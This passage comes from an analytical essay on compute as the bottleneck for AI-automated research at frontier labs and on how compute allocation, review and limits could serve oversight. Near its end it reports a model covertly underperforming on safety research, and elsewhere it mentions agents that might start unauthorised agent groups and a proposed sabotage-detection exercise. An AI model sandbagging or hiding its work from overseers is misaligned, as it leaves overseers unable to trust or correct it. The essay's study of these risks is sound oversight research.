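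Some of the staff METR interviewed described a shortage that fits this account. One said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months, but Tadepalli thinks that is true only because Anthropic can keep buying more compute.

#### Weak points in the reply

Tadepalli mostly infers the rise in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual allocation may have differed. Tadepalli also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, which is unlikely when a company has to take chips away from customers or from training, or buy them in a tight market.

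Tadepalli calculates that AI's part of the combined gain would reach 80 percent only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The company would then increase compute only by a factor of K^0.29, less than a third of the full adjustment on a logarithmic scale. If labour and compute are complements, AI's part stays below 75 percent even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling. He would be shocked if a leading company had adjusted so little in a year, since dividing up compute is among its most important decisions.

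METR's figure could also hold if labour had a larger weight, but spending suggests a smaller one. Staff accounted for about 41 percent of what Anthropic spent on staff and research and development compute in 2025. If labour's weight equals that share, AI's part of the acceleration falls to about a third.

The growth of Anthropic's total computing limits the argument. Its spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the total stayed on that trend, research compute could reach 2.5 times its own trend only by taking a larger share, which is impossible if research already used more than 40 percent. However, a fourfold average could hide a recent burst, and spending in dollars is an imperfect measure of computing.

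Part of the dispute is about how to credit AI. If AI made experiments easier to set up, and Anthropic responded by buying chips it would otherwise not have bought, one could reasonably say that AI caused the whole gain. Tadepalli's split instead measures how much progress would have sped up if experiment compute had stayed on its old trend. With an uplift of 2.5 and his weights, algorithms would have improved about 1.7 times as fast as before, and overall progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast. He therefore thinks his argument favours regulations that restrict research compute.

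### Anthropic's figures on AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three standing measures of what happens inside AI companies. They cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

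If the 26 percent of work that AI leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a tenfold uplift would therefore have to come from the other 74 percent, where people lead and AI assists.

Leading a project also takes judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview saw only the work up to that point and proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time, according to another Claude model that knew how the session ended. The best model of November 2025 did so 51 percent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments where the human had done badly, the test can show improvement between models but not that they choose better than people in general.

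In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly when tested on models of the size Anthropic sells.

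Outsiders cannot yet check the compute figures the way they can check test scores. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor such measures. To settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli, those evaluators would need a different breakdown, showing how much compute went to experiments, final training runs and serving customers each month since 2025.

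## What scarce experiments mean for the oversight of automated AI research

If computing power limits an AI company's research, the company has to choose which experiments to run, and each choice gives people a chance to check what its AI researchers are doing. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Someone has to assign those chips, so the company can record each request and have a reviewer read it before approving or refusing it. An agent that only thinks or writes code doesn't need similar permission. On this argument, a shortage of experiments helps overseers because AI labour can grow a hundredfold without increasing the number of large runs.

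### Allocation as a checkpoint

Much of what this oversight would need already exists. Chan and colleagues expect that AI companies track their computing meticulously to manage costs, and that pre-training runs take months of planning. They suggest adding a short survey to the sign-off for each major run, asking what part AI played in the decision. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

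When experiments wait in a queue, the chips can run other people's work while a reviewer checks a request, so a two-day review does little harm unless the experiment is urgent. Records of chip use could also expose unauthorised work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small group of agents running without human knowledge. Such a group would need chips, so its activity could appear in those records.

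The protection this gives depends on the size of useful experiments. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. The table shows how many experiments of each size that budget would buy, and how many full-time reviewers would be needed to check them at two working days per experiment.

| Size of each experiment | Cost of one | Experiments a year | Reviewers |
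|---|---|---|---|
| As large as GPT-4.5 | $350 million | 13 | 0.1 |
| A thousandth of that | $350,000 | 13,000 | 120 |
| A millionth of that | $350 | 13 million | 120,000 |

One person could check every full-size run in less than half a year. A company of OpenAI's size could also find 120 reviewers, though it might not want to. At $350 each, there would be too many experiments for people to review, and the half-hour runs in the alignment study by Chen and colleagues cost only about a dollar each.

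A company would therefore check only runs above some size. If OpenAI had spread its $4.5 billion evenly over the six powers of ten in run cost between $350 and $350 million, about 900 runs would have cost more than $350,000, and eight people could have reviewed them. Those runs would have used half of the money, and the other half would have paid for more than 900,000 experiments that no person reviewed.

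More experiments escape review as algorithms improve. At the 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, an experiment that costs $350,000 today would cost about $29,000 in two years and fall below the review threshold. Lowering the threshold to match would bring it back under review, but with the same experiment budget, reviewers would then have about twelve times as many runs to check.

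Some discoveries require large runs. Epoch AI's example is multi-query attention, a change that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of such changes, which would make large runs a good place to watch. But it adds that most software progress may come from better data, and a company can do much of that work without a large run.

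People also have to make the decision themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory, and their proposed survey would ask whether staff adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes. If one AI system writes the request and another ranks the queue, a person who always approves the top request adds little oversight.

### What other fields do

Medicine, physics and astronomy have each developed ways to police scarce experiments, mostly to stop honest researchers from fooling themselves.

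The United States opened its public register of clinical trials in 2000, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required teams to register a trial before enrolling patients, stating which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 percent).

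The likely reason is that earlier teams could pick the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed as well. For example, standard care for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

An AI company could require its agents to state, before each run, their hypothesis, the score they will use to judge it and the number of repeats. The scheduler that assigns chips records every run, so a reviewer could find any reruns that agents left out of their write-ups.

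Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the report. When a team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, it found 58 whose reported outcomes differed enough from the plan that it wrote to the journal. AI companies may have an advantage here, because this comparison is dull, well-defined work that AI can do at low cost.

Physicists hide the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis. An experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency and kept the number in sealed envelopes. The team could not tell whether its result agreed with theory until it opened the envelopes in 2021, so nobody on it could adjust the analysis towards a preferred answer.

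The nearest equivalent in AI research is a test set that agents can't see, which already helped the data-science agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe. It is harder to hide results from an agent that works inside the company's own systems than from a physicist, so the scores have to be stored on machines the agent can't access.

In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, tested their colleagues' vigilance by secretly adding a fake signal to the data. The colleagues analysed it for about six months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. Chan and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI companies. In a copy of the company's research environment, an AI system would be told to sabotage experiments or manipulate results, and the company would report what share of the attempts its overseers caught. The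 exercise can't show how often a system would attempt sabotage or manipulation without instructions.

Committees that allocate telescope time keep the people who request it separate from the people who grant it. AI companies could do the same for experiments, and could also rank proposals against each other and look for duplicates, as the James Webb Space Telescope's panels do. But these panels trust applicants' descriptions and judge only whether an observation is worth making. Overseers of AI research also have to ask whether a run is dangerous and whether the request describes it honestly. They would also need to review requests more often, because Webb's panels meet once a year and an AI company's queue can change completely in a day.

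### Human judgement as the second scarce input

All of these methods need people who can tell a good proposal or result from a bad one. If AI systems could do this as well as experts, companies could add reviewers as cheaply as researchers.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models judge research proposals in AI safety, where many questions have no automatic score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated each one from 1 to 5 and gave their confidence. The researchers discussed disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs where one proposal was judged better than the other. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of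 the time.

Guessing would give 50 percent. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Under the assumptions of the section on statistics, a model's 60 percent agreement with experts corresponds to a predictive validity of about 0.31, and a human researcher's 77 percent to about 0.75. The model would then have to choose among more than 6,000 proposals to find one as good as the human would find among ten. The comparison overstates human skill because Baig and colleagues left out the pairs on which people were unsure. The test measures only agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will prove valuable.

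Tests in other fields show a similar gap between executing research and choosing it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that four research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the directions these communities were taking but rarely their concrete approaches. Experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, so these were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

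Those experts, who didn't know which work came from AI, found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. This could mislead a busy reviewer, who may take clear writing as a sign of good research.

Models do better when experiments return a score, as in the test by Jaffe and Sherburn. Overseers could therefore let AI make more of the choices where there is a reliable score, and spend their own time on the rest.

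#### A conference with twice as many papers

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so theoretical computer science shows what happens when results are easy to test but judging them still takes work. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, had 1,665 entries, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

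The programme committee had already changed its rules. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, list their authors, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The limit of five evidently didn't prevent the flood. The video may help more because it tests whether a person understands the result, which a checked proof does not. It also shifts some of the reviewing from the committee to the authors. An AI company could similarly require a named employee to explain any large experiment that an agent proposes. Agents could then run only as many large experiments as employees could explain. This would slow research down, so a company in a race would be tempted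 to drop the rule.

### Anthropic's threshold

Companies could also act when AI has sped up research by a certain amount. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress in capabilities reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI's work on research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

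In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. According to Brinsa, the private version included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. METR had found this plausible even with the models of mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

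Scarce experiments matter for the second condition. Whether Anthropic has met it depends partly on Tadepalli's question of whether experiment compute bought to keep up with faster researchers should be credited to AI or counted as a separate input.

Overseers also get a late warning from a threshold based on progress when experiments are scarce. If labour were the only input, progress would double when AI doubled the amount of research work to oversee. Because experiments hold progress back, doubling it takes about ten times as much labour, by Cotra's estimate. By the time a company crosses the threshold, its staff may therefore face something like ten times as much code, analysis and argument as before. METR criticised a related gap in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the argument left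 out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

### Measuring oversight directly

Progress is a late signal, so overseers also need measures of the research process. Chan and colleagues propose 14, and the four in the table relate most directly to experiments and the people who judge them.

| What a company would record | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in decisions to launch large runs, divide compute or release models | Whether people still make the important choices | Staff may play down AI's role |
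| How compute divides between experiments, training, internal AI use and customers | A shift towards AI labour | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | How much there is to oversee | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Defects in AI-written work, by how closely people checked it | Whether review catches errors | Experts disagree about what counts as a defect in research |

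Companies would have to collect most of this data themselves, and they might understate how much they have automated for fear of regulation. They also regard the compute figures and records of decisions as highly sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting such data confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model create a further problem. A company could automate nearly all of its research and see little acceleration because one step, such as setting the overall direction, still needed a person. Automating that step might speed up progress dramatically, yet Chan and colleagues point out that it would barely change the measures.

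Anthropic already publishes a measure of how well its staff can oversee AI agents' actions on its systems and intervene in them. Wheatley's reason for concern is that an agent may now hand dozens of tasks to other agents. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would also verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

Oversight, as Chan and colleagues define it, requires being able to stop an agent and understanding the research well enough to know when to do so. AI can help with this understanding, since agents leave detailed logs that other AI systems can search, and people can watch agents continuously, which they wouldn't accept for colleagues. But staff who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice an error.

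### Limiting compute

Governments or groups of companies could restrict experiments as well as monitor them. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". If experiment compute is the scarce input, it is an obvious thing to restrict.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing in chip-hours, with details such as the user, model and type of work, and publish the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent, after which serving customers takes 51 percent. They argue that a basic log would not be robust enough because a company would have strong reasons to disguise its research as other work, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

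The effect of such a cut depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The table uses the CES formula with equal weights, for a fall in experiment compute from 66 to 20 with labour unchanged. The columns show how much algorithmic progress slows, depending on how much AI has already multiplied research labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour as before AI | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
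| σ = 0.5 | 53% slower | 68% slower | 69% slower |
| σ = 0.7 | 49% slower | 60% slower | 66% slower |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 45% slower | 45% slower | 45% slower |
| σ = 2 | 40% slower | 20% slower | 8% slower |

If labour and experiments are complements, a limit on experiments becomes more powerful as AI labour becomes plentiful. If they are substitutes, the limit becomes almost useless, because a company can replace most of the lost experiments with more AI labour.

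But AI researchers run on chips too, so a limit that also covers their computing cuts both researchers and experiments. If both fall from 66 to 20, the formula gives a 70 percent slowdown at every value of σ. A rule that counts an AI researcher's own computing as research is therefore much safer than one that counts only training runs. Such a rule is hard to enforce because, in a log, a coding agent working for a customer looks much like one improving the next model. The slowdown also shrinks over time as better algorithms let the remaining chips run more researchers and more tests.

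Limits on the size of individual training runs are weaker still. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's frontier AI law applies only to models above that size. Kaplan says that algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

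### Limiting capability

A limit on what models can do would avoid the dispute over σ, because it would apply regardless of how a company combined labour and experiments. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

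OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company commit not to pass a given level on a measure such as perplexity until it reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training but before the later stages of training. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one fifth, its perplexity is 5, and a lower figure means better prediction.

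Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. It misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could game it easily, and a limit based on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

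Cheap research labour makes that last objection more serious. Companies can move automated researchers from pre-training to reinforcement learning far more quickly than they could retrain human staff. A limit on one stage would shift the work to another, much as the scientists who lost their equipment moved to other questions. Broader capability tests would be harder to evade this way, but models already score close to the maximum on many of them.

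### Whether safety research gains more from cheap labour

If safety research needs less compute than capabilities research, plentiful AI labour should speed it up more. Suppose both follow a Cobb-Douglas function, with a labour weight of 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for capabilities. Ten times the labour with the same compute would then make safety research 6.3 times faster and capabilities research 3.2 times faster. The work of the agents that reduced bad behaviour in small models, using half-hour runs on one chip, is an example of safety research that gained a great deal from plentiful labour. On this view, a shortage of compute helps because it slows capabilities research more than safety research.

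The weights of 0.8 and 0.5 are assumptions, and safety research sometimes needs a lot of compute. Researchers often have to repeat their work on the largest models, since a method that works on small ones may fail there. The most serious dangers may also appear only in the most capable systems.

The stronger objection is that some safety research depends on human judgement. Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which requires deciding what a model believes and intends. Suppose half of safety research can be scored and speeds up without limit, while the other half depends on human judgement and doesn't speed up. If the field needs both halves, safety research speeds up at most twofold, and the advantage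 in the previous example disappears.

AI systems may also do safety research badly on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a leading model did so without revealing it. If so, human reviewers would have to check safety work even more closely than other research.

Companies decide how much of the plentiful research labour goes to safety, and they may use it for capabilities instead. A limit on compute for capabilities research, like Dean and Larsen's, would change that choice by leaving AI researchers with chips they could use only for other work. The limit would require distinguishing the two kinds of research, which is hard because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

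Chan and colleagues propose that companies ask their safety and capabilities teams the same questions about how much AI speeds them up. The answers would have the usual faults of self-reports, but comparing the teams' answers would take little effort and would show whether the advantage for safety exists in practice.
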